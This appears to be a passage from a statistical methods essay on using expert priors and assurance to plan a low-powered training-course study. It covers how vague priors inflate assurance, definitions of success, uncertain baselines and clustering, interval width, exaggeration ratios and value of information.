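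They prefer to set the target for average power over the effects that would matter, which they call expected power. This can reach 80% or 90% whatever the prior. For the training course, an average power of 80% over all positive effects requires about 530 people per arm. A target of 80% could therefore mean 289 people per arm for power at the prior mean, 393 for power at a gain of 0.2, 530 for expected power, or 4,200 for assurance. The 80% is also a convention. In one of their examples, 80% is the best target if a correct positive result is worth about 1,700 times the cost of enrolling one patient, and 90% is best if it is worth about 6,000 times that cost.

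All of these sample sizes are too large for the training team, but it can still use assurance to decide whether to run the study at the size it has and to compare ways of running it. Gualavisi and colleagues compare two outcomes that a company could measure in the same experiment. The first has a standard error of 0.002, but changes to the website typically move it by only 0.001. The second has a standard error of 0.005, and the changes typically move it by 0.01. The first looks better if the company compares the smallest effect each can detect, but its power averaged over the likely effects is 8%, against 38% for the second.

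A sponsor may reasonably fund a study with low assurance if success would be valuable enough, as Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assurance methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect*.

### How a vague prior flatters a weak study

Decision makers who are used to seeing 80% or 90% power in a protocol tend to ask why the assurance is lower. Rufibach (2023), in *Assurance in drug development*, replies that they shouldn't compare the two figures. For any symmetric prior with a single peak, assurance is lower than power at the prior mean when that power is above 50%, and higher when it is below 50%, as it usually is in small studies.

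The reason is the shape of the power curve. At the pooled mean of 0.23, the training study has 25% power. If the true effect were 0.2 higher, power would be 66%, a rise of 41 points. If it were 0.2 lower, power would be 4%, a fall of only 21 points, because power can't go below zero. A wider prior therefore adds more to average power through larger effects than it takes away through smaller ones.

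Suppose all three experts become twice as unsure, so that the standard deviations of their priors double while the medians stay the same.

| | Assurance, original priors | Assurance, doubled spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 56% | 53% |
| Expert B | 25% | 33% |
| Expert C | 19% | 30% |
| Linear pool | 33% | 39% |

Expert A's assurance falls because her median is above the cut-off of 0.358. The other two experts have medians below it, so their assurances rise, and so does the pooled assurance. This happens without any new evidence that the course works, and even though the probability that it helps at all drops from 85% to 72%. If the spreads kept growing, the assurance would approach 50%, so a team could make this study look better by choosing experts who know nothing about teaching.

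Rufibach found the same pattern in a drug trial, using priors equivalent to 50, 100 or 200 events of earlier data. More data raised the assurance from 70% to 76% and then 81% when the prior was centred on a strong effect, but lowered it from 37% to 33% and then 29% when the prior was centred closer to no effect than the trial's cut-off. He warns companies to be very careful about using assurance to choose the size of the earlier trial, since a smaller trial could give a higher assurance.

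I would treat this as the main danger of using assurance for low-powered studies.

The team can guard against being misled by a vague prior by looking at assurance and the probability of a benefit together. If assurance rises while the probability of a benefit falls, the rise comes from the vagueness of the prior. The team can also recalculate assurance with narrower and wider priors before quoting a figure to a funder.

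### What counts as success

Assurance counts every significant result in the course's favour, even when the course has no effect or one too small to matter. Spiegelhalter and Freedman's original version counted only correct conclusions. Kunzmann and colleagues also require the true effect to be large enough to be relevant, though they accept that the choice of definition depends on who is using it. A company that only wants to sell a drug may count any significant result, but a regulator wouldn't.

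For the training study, with 0.2 as the smallest worthwhile gain, the definitions give these figures.

| Definition of success | Probability |
|---|---|
| Significant result in the course's favour (assurance) | 33% |
| Significant result, and the true effect is at least 0.2 | 30% |
| Significant result, if the true effect is at least 0.2 (expected power) | 55% |
| Correct decision about whether the course helps | 48% |

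The first two rows differ by 3 points, nearly all from true gains too small to be worth the fees. False positives, where the course has no benefit or does harm, account for about a tenth of a point. The third row is higher because it leaves out gains below 0.2, which have a 45% probability. The third row's figure describes the design more than the course, so a team that quotes it should also give the probability of a worthwhile gain, which also happens to be 55%.

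The last row uses the definition of success from *Rethinking Probability of Success as Bayes Utility* (De Santis, Gubbiotti and Mariani, 2025), which counts a trial as successful if it finds a benefit that exists or finds no significant benefit when there is none. Under this definition, the probability of success approaches 100% as the sample grows, whatever the prior. The definition also leads to smaller sample sizes when the prior gives the treatment a real chance of not working.

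This definition overrates low-powered studies. A study that enrolled nobody and always reported "no significant benefit" would be right 15% of the time under the pooled prior. Expert C, the most pessimistic of the three, gives the training study a 51% chance of a correct decision, while expert B gives it 34%. C's figure is higher largely because he thinks the course may well be worse, and a small study will rarely find a benefit whether or not there is one.

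Sponsors can also set their own criteria for success. For a combination of two approved drugs, GSK wanted two trials that each gave a significant result and an observed effect above 0.4. Best reports 56% assurance for the proposed design. Some teams define success through a Bayesian analysis of the results. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* calls this a fully Bayesian design. The training team uses a hybrid design, with the prior for planning and a conventional test for the analysis.

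Assurance calculations also differ in what they average over. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) averages power over uncertain event rates and similar inputs while holding the treatment effect at its target. The result is also called assurance, but it is the chance of success if the true effect equals the target. According to *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, researchers have used assurance almost exclusively when the assumed effect is an estimate. That makes sense, because a smallest worthwhile difference has no probability distribution to average over.

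### When there is no formula

The normal formula won't work if the prior is skewed, the trial is tiny or the analysis has several stages. The team can then simulate the study many times:

1. Pick expert A, B or C at random, with probabilities equal to their weights.
2. Draw a true effect from that expert's curve.
3. Generate test scores for 60 people in each arm, given that effect.
4. Analyse the scores exactly as the study plan says, and record whether the result meets the success criterion.
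5. Repeat, and take the share of successes as the assurance.

With 10,000 repetitions, the answer is typically off by about half a percentage point. If the team has a formula for the power at each effect size, it can skip the simulated scores and average the powers, which takes fewer repetitions.

Simulation is especially useful when the experts are uncertain about several things. Some immunotherapies for cancer take months to have any effect. In one lung cancer trial, survival in the two arms was about the same for three months and then began to differ. Salsbury and colleagues therefore ask experts how likely it is that survival will ever differ, how likely a delay is if it does, how long the delay could last, and how large the effect could be afterwards. Each simulated trial draws a value for each. Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment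 effects using elicited prior distributions*, add interim analyses, at which a trial can stop early because it has succeeded or success has become unlikely. They advise timing the first interim analysis by the experts' beliefs about the delay, since an analysis done too early could end a trial of a drug that works.

A trial's assurance also changes if the trial continues after an interim analysis. In an example from Rufibach, the assurance is 70% at the start. Halfway through, an independent committee checks only whether the treated patients are doing at least as well as the controls. If the trial continues, everyone else learns that the trial passed this check, and the assurance rises to 80%.

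### The average and the spread of power

A study can have an assurance of 33% because its power is close to 33% at every plausible effect, or because it is almost certain to succeed if the treatment works and almost certain to fail if it doesn't. Rufibach asks whether a single average can sensibly summarize such different situations.

He derives the whole distribution of power from the prior. In the simplest case, the prior is centred on the cut-off and its standard deviation equals the study's standard error, so every value of power from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the prior is wider, power piles up near 0% and 100% in a bathtub-shaped distribution. He tried several other shapes of prior, and none gave a single-peaked distribution under realistic assumptions for a large drug trial.

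In the training study, the standard error is about as large as the experts' own uncertainty, so the distribution of power has a different shape. With 60 people per arm, the quartiles of power under the pooled prior are 6%, 23% and 55%. There is a 32% chance that power is below 10% and only a 7% chance that it is above 90%. With 4,200 per arm, the distribution is bathtub-shaped, with a 17% chance that power is below 10% and a 76% chance that it is above 90%.

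Kunzmann and colleagues compare sample sizes based on average power with those based on quantiles, using a hypothetical trial with survival as the outcome. The four rules they compare all target 80% power and include only effects large enough to be relevant.

| Rule | Patients |
|---|---|
| 80% power at the smallest relevant effect | 3,140 |
| 90% chance that power is at least 80% | 834 |
| Average power of 80% | 218 |
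| 50% chance that power is at least 80% | 120 |

Even if the effect is relevant, the trial with 218 patients has about a one-in-five chance of having less than 50% power. The average still looks reasonable because very high power at large effects offsets poor power at small ones.

Averaging power has some advantages over using a quantile. A quantile requires the team to choose a second number, such as the 90% in the table. Kunzmann and colleagues see no standard choice, even though moving from 90% to 50% cuts the trial from 834 patients to 120. A quantile rule also ignores how far power falls short when it misses the target. And when a team is deciding whether to run one particular study, the spread in power doesn't change the odds of success. The chance is 33% whether power is certainly 33% or has a one-in-three chance of being 100% and is otherwise zero.

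The spread of power across the prior helps the team decide what to change. If power is mediocre across most of the prior, more participants or a more precise test would help. If power is already near 0% or 100% at every effect size in the prior, only better knowledge of the treatment would help.

*Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power* (2020) points out that the average depends on a "freely assigned belief" about the effect. It avoids the prior by drawing conclusions about power directly from an earlier trial's data, much as a confidence interval does for an effect. This is attractive when a good earlier trial exists, but the training team has none, which is why it asked experts.

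The plan should therefore report the 33% together with the 85% chance that the course helps at all, the three experts' separate figures and the quartiles of power. It would also help a funder used to conventional plans to know that this study has a 12% chance of reaching the customary 80% power.

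## Uncertainty about baselines, variances and clustering

The calculation behind the training study's 33% assurance assumes that only the course's effect is unknown. It also depends on the standard deviation of the test scores, the number of people who will attend and sit the final test, and how alike people in the same class will be. A trial with a yes-or-no outcome also needs the control group's success rate. Statisticians call these other inputs *nuisance parameters* because estimating them isn't the purpose of the study.

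An error in the assumed baseline, variance or clustering can harm the plan as much as an error in the assumed effect. A team planning for an effect of 0.3 with 60 people per arm would expect 38% power.

| What turns out differently | Power |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| The effect is 0.2 | 19% |
| The standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, with the same gain in marks | 19% |
| A quarter of those assigned to the new course never attend, which nobody had allowed for | 23% |
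| A fifth of each arm misses the final test | 31% |
| People learn in classes of ten, and 5% of the variation in scores is between classes | 28% |
| The last three together | 16% |

Poor uptake raises the required sample size more than the same rate of dropout does. If a quarter of each arm misses the test, the team needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as many people. If a quarter of the treated arm never attends, the average effect shrinks by a quarter, and the team needs 1/0.75² = 1.78 times as many.

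The team asked for effects in standard deviations, which hides one of these risks. If all three experts assumed a standard deviation of 10 marks when working out their answers, but the standard deviation among the people who enrol is 15, the assurance would be 20% instead of 33%.

### How far off these inputs usually are

Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, describe a trial of two low-fat diets planned with 60 people per arm. The planners wanted 80% power to detect a difference of 0.26 mmol/L in cholesterol and assumed a standard deviation of 0.52. The observed standard deviation was 0.78, so the power to detect that difference was only 45%. Reaching 80% would have required 142 people per arm.

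One study measured the gaps between assumed and observed standard deviations and success rates in 147 published trials, then simulated trials with errors of the same size. Each simulated trial was planned for 80% power, and the treatment effect was always exactly as assumed. Among trials with a continuous outcome, such as a test score, 23% had less than 60% power and 41% had more than 90%. The 23% is a rough figure because only 21 of the 147 published trials supplied a standard deviation. No simulated trial with a yes-or-no outcome had less than 60% power, perhaps because a success rate is easier to picture than a standard deviation.

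It is less clear whether planners tend to err in one direction. The errors in those 21 standard deviations averaged about zero, but an earlier review that Tavernier and Giraudeau cite found that the observed value exceeded the assumed one in 80% of trials. *Sample size calculations in pediatric clinical trials conducted in an ICU* also found more underestimates than overestimates. Its six trials with continuous outcomes had a combined planned sample of 846 patients but needed 1,044. One likely cause is that planners take the standard deviation from a single-centre pilot, whose patients resemble one another more than those in the main trial will.

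Some researchers re-estimate the standard deviation partway through a trial and adjust the sample size. This wouldn't help the training team, which must wait six months for its first scores and can't afford more people.

### Asking for a standard deviation

Few experts can say what the standard deviation of an outcome is, let alone how unsure they are about it. Alhussain and Oakley (2020), in *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, ask about a share of patients instead:

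1. Tell the expert to suppose that the treatment works and has its expected average effect, m.
2. Choose a meaningful threshold k, such as the smallest improvement that would matter to a patient.
3. Ask what share of treated patients would still fall below the threshold, and get a low and a high answer. Treat these as the 5th and 95th percentiles of her belief.
4. Convert each share ω into a standard deviation, assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve:

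σ = (k − m) / Φ⁻¹(ω)

where Φ⁻¹(ω) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share ω to its left.

5. Fit a distribution to 1/σ², usually a gamma or a log-normal curve.

The assurance simulation then draws a standard deviation as well as an effect for each imaginary study.

Their worked example is an invented trial of an arthritis drug. The expert expects the drug, if it works, to lower a marker of inflammation by 0.4 on average, and a patient needs a reduction of 0.2 to benefit. She thinks that between 20% and 40% of treated patients would have a smaller reduction than that, which implies a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.8. The required sample size rises with the square of the standard deviation, so the trial would need 11 times as many patients at the top of her range as at the bottom.

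With 20 patients per arm, the chance of success if the drug works is roughly 85% at the low standard deviation and 40% at the high one. Averaged over her prior, it is about 69%. A planner who assumed a single standard deviation could have reported almost any figure between 40% and 85%, depending on the value chosen.

The same kind of question works for the training course. In another of their examples, exam marks average 60, and the expert is certain that between 25% and 45% of students score from 60 to 70, so the standard deviation must be between 6 and 15.

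The threshold shouldn't be too close to the average. In the arthritis example, an expert who said 45% instead of 40% would double the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.6, and few people can tell those two shares apart. Alhussain and Oakley also suggest checking the expert's answers by simulating a study with one patient per arm. When they changed the answers to 5% and 10%, even this tiny study had a 41% chance of almost settling whether the drug worked. An expert who sees that will probably want to allow for more variation between patients.

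Unlike Ouyang and colleagues with the stroke clinicians, they don't ask experts to update their beliefs on imaginary data, because they doubt that people weigh such data correctly. That criticism seems fair, but their own evidence is two made-up examples, so nobody yet knows whether real experts give better answers to the question about shares.

### Why the baseline and the effect belong together

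With a yes-or-no outcome, power depends on the control group's success rate. Whether a low rate raises or lowers power depends on how the treatment works. If a course doubles the pass rate, 60 people per arm give 69% power when the control rate is 20%, but only 18% when it is 5%. Active Site's laboratory trial of AI assistance also lost power because of a low control rate. If the course instead adds 15 percentage points, 60 people per arm give 60% power when the control rate is 10%, but 38% when it is 40%.

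So the team can't ask about the baseline and the effect as if they were unrelated. Suppose an instructor thinks that the usual course has a pass rate of either 50% or 80%, each equally likely, and that the new course would halve the number of failures. The new pass rate would then be 75% or 90%. If the team records the possible rates for each course but not which ones go together, it will count four combinations instead of two.

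| Usual course | New course | Probability she gives it | Probability if the rates were independent | Power with 60 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 25% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 75% | 0% | 25% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 34% |

Her assurance is 59%, and the independent version gives 54%. The gap is small only because two errors in the independent version happen to nearly cancel. It wrongly allows for a 40-point gain, which raises the assurance, and for harm, which lowers it. In a very large study these errors would no longer cancel. Her assurance would approach 100%, since she is certain that the course helps, but the independent version would level off at 75%.

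Treating the *gain* as independent of the control rate is no better. Her gains are 25 and 10 points, and adding 25 points to a control rate of 80% gives a pass rate of 105%.

Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, avoid this problem by giving separate priors to the control rate and the log odds ratio. They argue that beliefs about these two are more likely to be independent than beliefs about the two success rates. This works fairly well for the instructor, since an odds ratio of 3 would raise a control rate of 50% to 75%, and one of 80% to 92%, which is close to what she said.

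Doctors don't have to think in odds ratios to use it. Hampson and colleagues, who were planning a trial in a rare childhood disease of the blood vessels, asked each expert four questions:

- What is the remission rate on the standard drug?
- What rate are you 75% sure it exceeds?
- How likely is it that the new drug has a higher remission rate?
- How likely is it that the standard drug's rate is more than 10 points higher?

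The first two answers determined the prior for the control rate, and a computer search found the prior for the odds ratio that matched the other two. Two more questions, about the remission rate on the new drug, served as a check. If those answers had differed greatly from the fitted curves, the statistician would have asked the expert to reconsider.

An expert may believe that even the odds ratio depends on the baseline, for example because weaker students gain more from the course. The team then has to ask about the effect at each of several control rates. O'Hagan's *SHELF* has included a template for this since version 4.

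### Fixing the effect and spreading the rest

Past trials are often a better source than experts for nuisance parameters, since every trial has a control group. In *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates*, Chen, Röver and colleagues used the control groups of 62 asthma trials to predict the yearly rate of asthma attacks in a new trial and how much that rate varies between patients. They fixed the treatment effect at a 50% reduction in attacks, which they considered clinically relevant.

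With the median prediction for each input, the trial needed 105 patients per arm for 80% power. It needed 210 per arm for the power to average 80% over the predictions, and 585 for a 90% chance that the power was at least 80%. The required sample size also depended on which past trials the researchers used. For severe asthma, the median predictions gave 41 patients per arm when the researchers used only the 14 severe-asthma trials, and 88 when they used all 62 trials to estimate how much patients differ.

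This hybrid of power and assurance puts priors only on the nuisance parameters, so it doesn't measure how likely the treatment is to work. The training team would still need its experts' prior for the effect.

The hybrid is especially useful for trials that randomise whole groups, such as hospitals or schools. People in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. With m people in each group, a trial needs

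1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many people as one that randomises individuals. This also affects the training study, although it randomises individuals, because each arm then learns in classes. Adding people to existing classes has a limit, too. If ρ is 0.05, 12 classes can never be worth more than 12/0.05 = 240 independent people, however large they get.

Small studies give very poor estimates of ρ. The feasibility study for ICONS, a British trial of a bladder-training programme after stroke, had 413 patients in 12 groups and produced an estimate of zero. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, therefore collected 34 estimates of ρ from 16 trials. Eight members of the trial team, including a stroke survivor, rated how relevant each estimate was, rather than guessing ρ themselves. The resulting distribution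 had a median of 0.03 and a 95% range from 0.001 to 0.33.

In *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson replanned the trial using this whole distribution. They fixed the effect at 2.52 points on a symptom questionnaire, the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Every row below uses a target of 80%.

| Rule | Patients, 50 stroke units | Patients, 40 units | Patients, 30 units |
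|---|---|---|---|
| Power, with ρ at its median | 450 | 480 | 570 |
| Assurance, prior on ρ only | 550 | 680 | 900 |
| Assurance, priors on ρ, the standard deviation and the variation in unit size | 600 | 720 | 1,050 |
| Power, with all three at their upper quartiles | 1,150 | 2,280 | Over 3,000 |

They then rebuilt the prior for ρ without the four least relevant trials. Its median barely moved, so the power calculation still gave a sample size of 450 patients in 50 units. The sample size from the assurance calculation, which used priors on all three inputs, rose from 600 to 750 because the new prior gave more probability to high correlations, a change that the median didn't show. With 40 units, it rose from 720 to 960.

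High correlations matter so much because enrolling more patients per unit can't make up for them. If the true ρ were 0.33, 50 units would give only about 39% power, however many patients each enrolled.

Uncertainty about ρ raises the required sample size only when the target power is above about 50%. Below that, it raises the average power and so makes the study look better, just as a vague prior for the effect does. If the training team knew that ρ was 0.05, its power at an effect of 0.3 would be 28%. If it knew only that ρ was equally likely to be 0 or 0.10, the average power would be 30%. A team with a small study should therefore report the power at a high value of ρ next to the average.

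### SPEEDY: priors on everything

SPEEDY is a British trial in which ambulance crews redirect some stroke patients to hospitals that can remove the clot. It randomises 150 ambulance stations, and its two main outcomes are the time from first symptoms to clot removal and the share of patients who have the clot removed. In *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance*, Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues put priors on the effects on both outcomes and on all the nuisance parameters.

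They asked the trial's two co-leads, separately, for medians and quartiles. The experts declined to judge how unevenly the stations would recruit, because they thought this could be estimated better from existing data, so the researchers based that prior on the number of staff at each station. The training team could likewise take the spread of scores, the dropout rate and the similarity within classes from old records, and ask its experts only about the effect.

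The expert columns below give the centre of each prior. The original plan aimed for 90% power and the new calculation for 90% assurance.

| | Original plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of the time (minutes) | 120 | 133 | 147 |
| Share with clot removed, control group | 13% | 23% | 12% |
| Odds ratio for clot removal | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
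| Patients needed for the time outcome | 564 | 150 | 150 |
| Patients needed for the share outcome | 894 | 4,800 | 1,650 |

For the time outcome, both experts expected more variation than the plan allowed for, which alone would have made the trial larger, but they also expected a larger effect, which reduced the sample size by more. The plan used 30 minutes, the smallest worthwhile saving, whereas the experts forecast the actual saving. The sample of 150 patients, one per station, looks too small for expert 2. A rough calculation from the published priors, using a one-sided 5% test, gives about 88% assurance for expert 1 but only about 73% for expert 2.

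The researchers also calculated sample sizes using an average of the two experts' priors. For the time saved, this average has a standard deviation of 44.5 minutes, which is what quantile averaging gives. A linear pool would have a standard deviation of 58 minutes, because the experts' central estimates are an hour apart.

For the share outcome, the experts' uncertainty about the effect explains the larger samples better than the pessimism Aloufi and colleagues cite, since the experts' central odds ratios almost match the plan's. This is particularly true for expert 1, whose prior leaves a 7% chance that the scheme doesn't increase clot removal at all. Under that prior, no trial could have more than about 93% assurance, so a target of 90% requires a very large sample. With 3,750 patients, expert 1's assurance is already about 87%, and raising it to 90% takes another thousand patients.

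## What a study of fixed size can deliver: interval width, exaggeration and value

Most sample-size rules start from a target and work out how many people to enrol. The training team can't do that because it can afford only 120 people. It can still use its experts' prior to forecast what a study of that size would show and whether the answer would be worth having.

### Where the interval will fall

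If the team knows the standard deviation of the test score, the width of the confidence interval doesn't depend on the effect. With 60 people per arm, the interval extends 0.36 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, whether the course adds nothing or adds 0.8. Maxwell, Kelley and Rausch (2008), in *Sample Size Planning for Statistical Power and Accuracy in Parameter Estimation*, consider this a major advantage of planning for width, because the planner doesn't have to guess the effect first.

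Even a study with good power can have a wide interval. The half-width is about 0.7 times the effect that the study has 80% power to detect, since 1.96/2.8 = 0.7. In an example from Maxwell and colleagues, a researcher enrols 64 people per arm to get 80% power at an effect of 0.5, and then observes exactly that effect. The interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85, so the true effect could be below Cohen's benchmark for a small effect (0.2) or above his benchmark for a large one (0.8).

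The team needs the prior to forecast where the interval will fall. The interval rules out an effect as large as 0.5 if the estimate is below 0.5 − 0.358 = 0.142. Under the experts' forecasts of the estimate, which the team has already used for assurance, the chance of this is 19% for A, 40% for B and 56% for C, with an average of 38%.

| The 95% interval | Chance under the pooled prior |
|---|---|
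| Lies wholly above 0 | 33% |
| Lies wholly below 0.5 | 38% |
| Contains both 0 and 0.5 | 29% |
| Lies wholly above 0.2 | 14% |
| Lies wholly below 0.2 | 9% |

The study therefore has a 71% chance of ruling out either no benefit or a benefit of 0.5. But the team cares most about 0.2, the smallest gain worth the fees, and the interval has a 77% chance of including it.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the width does depend on the effect and the baseline. Suppose the new course raises the pass rate by 15 percentage points. With 60 people per arm, the interval extends about 13 points to either side if the usual pass rate is 10%, and about 17 points if it is 50%. The same observed gain would be significant only in the first case.

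### Planning for a narrow interval

Maxwell and colleagues choose the sample size that makes the interval as narrow as the researcher wants. For the training study, a half-width of 0.25 standard deviations would take 123 people per arm.

In practice, researchers calculate the interval from the standard deviation in their sample, which may be higher than the true one. Maxwell and colleagues therefore have the planner set a *tolerance*, the acceptable probability that the interval will be too wide. If the true standard deviation of the test scores is 1, the half-width of the training study's interval has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding 0.38.

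Kelley calls the probability of a narrow enough interval "assurance", which is confusing because it has nothing to do with the 33% chance of a significant result. Some Bayesian statisticians use the word in the same way. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability to decide how many blood samples to test each week in an epidemic. The method relies on a model's forecast, and it overestimates the probability when the forecast is wrong. In one simulation, after an unexpected change in transmission, the calculated probability stayed at 96%, but only 89% of the intervals were narrow enough.

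Bayesian planners usually work with a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true effect with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. Its width can depend on data that nobody has seen yet, so they need a rule for dealing with all the possible datasets:

- The **average length criterion** fixes the probability at, say, 95% and requires the interval's average width to be below a limit.
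- The **average coverage criterion** fixes the width and requires the interval to contain 95% of the probability on average.
- The **worst outcome criterion** requires both the width and the 95% to hold for every possible dataset. A milder version leaves out the least likely datasets.

The averages are taken over the datasets that the prior predicts. For a difference between two means with a known standard deviation, all three rules give the same sample size, because every dataset gives the same interval width.

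For percentages, the required sample size can depend heavily on the criterion used. M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson (2008), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions*, consider a prior that puts much of its probability on rates near 0% or 100%, where intervals are narrow. To estimate the rate with a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide, a survey needs 151 people under the average length criterion and 226 under the average coverage criterion. Allowing for the worst outcome, a rate near 50%, takes about 380 people.

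The prior also reduces the sample size if the team uses it in the analysis. Zheng, Jaki and Wason (2022), in *Bayesian sample size determination using commensurate priors to leverage preexperimental data*, give a formula that, for two equal arms, becomes

n = 2σ² × (4 × 1.96²/w² − 1/s²)

where w is the full width of the interval and s is the standard deviation of the prior. For a half-width of 0.25, the pooled prior cuts the requirement from 123 people per arm to 88.

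This saving is risky with expert priors. Expert B's prior already gives a 95% range of only 0.29 to either side, so a target of 0.30 would require no participants. Zheng and colleagues accept that a new experiment may add little or nothing to a narrow enough prior. That makes sense if the prior comes from good earlier trials, but if it comes from one person's opinion, the formula allows a confident expert to replace the study. The training team is using its prior only for planning, so it should use the 123. Joseph and Bélisle's *mu.mblalc*, a function for the statistics program R, is meant for investigators who use a prior this way.

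### Exaggeration and sign errors

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) examine the significant results that a given design would produce. They assume a true effect δ, based on evidence from outside the study, and calculate two quantities besides power. The *exaggeration ratio*, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. The *sign error rate*, or Type S (sign) error rate, is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

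With λ = δ/SE, and φ(x) for the height of the standard bell curve at x,

sign error rate = Φ(−1.96 − λ) / power

exaggeration ratio ≈ 1 + φ(1.96 − λ) / (λ × power)

The second formula leaves out significant results in the wrong direction, which hardly matter unless power is very low. If the course adds 0.2, then λ is 1.10, power is 19%, and the ratio is 1 + 0.275/(1.10 × 0.19), or about 2.3.

| True effect | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
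|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.43 | 8.6 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.44 | 4.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.46 | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 0.48 | 1.6 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.57 | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |

In the third column, the average significant estimate rises only from 0.43 to 0.48 when the true effect rises from 0.05 to 0.3, so a significant estimate gives little information about the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%.

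A study with thousands of participants can still be too small if the effect is small relative to the standard error. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Known influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by about 1 point or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference here to be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant estimate would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

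Calculating power from a study's own estimate can hide low power and exaggeration. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical trial of a cognitive treatment with 31 people per arm and an estimated effect of 0.90. If the researchers use 0.90 to calculate power, they get 94%. But power is only 16%, and the exaggeration ratio 2.6, if the true effect is 0.25, which they had thought plausible before the trial.

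### Averaging exaggeration over a prior

Altoè and colleagues also replace the single plausible effect with a distribution. In their example, the effect follows a bell curve centred on 0.40 and cut off at 0.20 and 0.60. Averaging over this distribution gives a power of 35% and an exaggeration ratio of 1.73.

The cut-off at 0.20 matters because the exaggeration ratio grows without limit as the true effect approaches zero, so its average over any of the training experts' priors is infinite. It's better to average the estimates and the true effects separately. The team can simulate the study as it would for assurance, keep only the runs with a significant result in the course's favour, and compare the two averages.

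| | Average significant estimate | Average true effect behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Expert B | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Expert C | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Linear pool | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Under the pooled prior, a significant estimate overshoots the true effect by 0.12, or 28%. This is much less than the exaggeration at a true effect of 0.2, where a significant estimate is 2.3 times the true effect, because most significant results come from the larger effects that the prior allows. The 28% figure is only as reliable as the prior, and it will be too low if the experts are too hopeful about large effects.

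Only about 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign. But if the study finds that the new course is significantly worse, that finding has about a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, because the experts think the course is probably beneficial.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens and his coauthors argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these calculations don't improve designs or interpretation. Two of those coauthors, Altoè and Enrico Toffalini, recommended the calculations in 2020 but would now rather test whether an effect exceeds a minimum worthwhile size, and report the *critical effect size*, the smallest estimate that could reach significance. They still see a use for the two errors in teaching. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, adds that the sign error is an incoherent idea because it only rules out an effect of exactly zero, which has no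 probability anyway.

Gelman replied on the same page that he does recommend the calculations widely. He rarely uses them himself because he rarely selects results by significance, the practice they were meant to expose. He also tells students never to collect data before simulating the study.

For the training team, the disagreement is mostly about presentation. Readers can compare the critical effect size of 0.36 directly with the experts' medians of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. A test against the minimum worthwhile gain of 0.2 is also easy to explain, though it has only a 14% chance of success. Of the three, only the comparison of 0.56 with 0.44 shows how far to mark down a significant estimate.

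### What a non-significant result can teach

A study can change people's beliefs a good deal without reaching significance. If the prior and the sampling error are both normal, the variance of belief after the study follows from

1 / new variance = 1 / prior variance + 1 / SE²

For the training study, this is 1/0.056 + 1/0.033 = 48, so the new variance is 0.021. The standard deviation of belief falls from 0.24 to about 0.14. The pool isn't exactly normal, but the formula is close enough. The prior carries about as much information as 36 people per arm, and the study adds 60 more per arm.

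An estimate of 0.3 would raise the pooled probability of a worthwhile gain from 55% to 68%, while an estimate of −0.1 would cut it to 12%. Both estimates would be non-significant, so a reader who looked only at significance would treat them alike.

### What the information is worth

The statistician Dennis Lindley objected that rules about interval width aren't fully Bayesian, because they don't weigh the information against the cost of collecting it. Decision theorists have a method for doing that, which Manathunga and colleagues trace to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer on how many items a buyer should inspect before accepting a batch.

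The *expected value of sample information* is how much seeing a study's results first improves a decision, on average. *Value of Information* (2017) also defines the *expected value of perfect information*, which is what the decision maker would gain by learning the truth exactly and is the most that any study can be worth.

Suppose a college has to choose between the two courses. The new one costs $100 more per student, and a gain of 0.2 is just worth that. The calculation goes as follows:

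1. Without a study, the college looks at the prior mean, m = 0.233. This is above the threshold, k = 0.2, so it would choose the new course.
2. After a study, it would look at the updated mean instead, and switch to the usual course if that fell below 0.2.
3. Nobody knows the updated mean in advance, but the prior predicts its distribution. For a normal prior, it is normal, with mean m and standard deviation t = s²/√(s² + SE²). Here t is 0.187.
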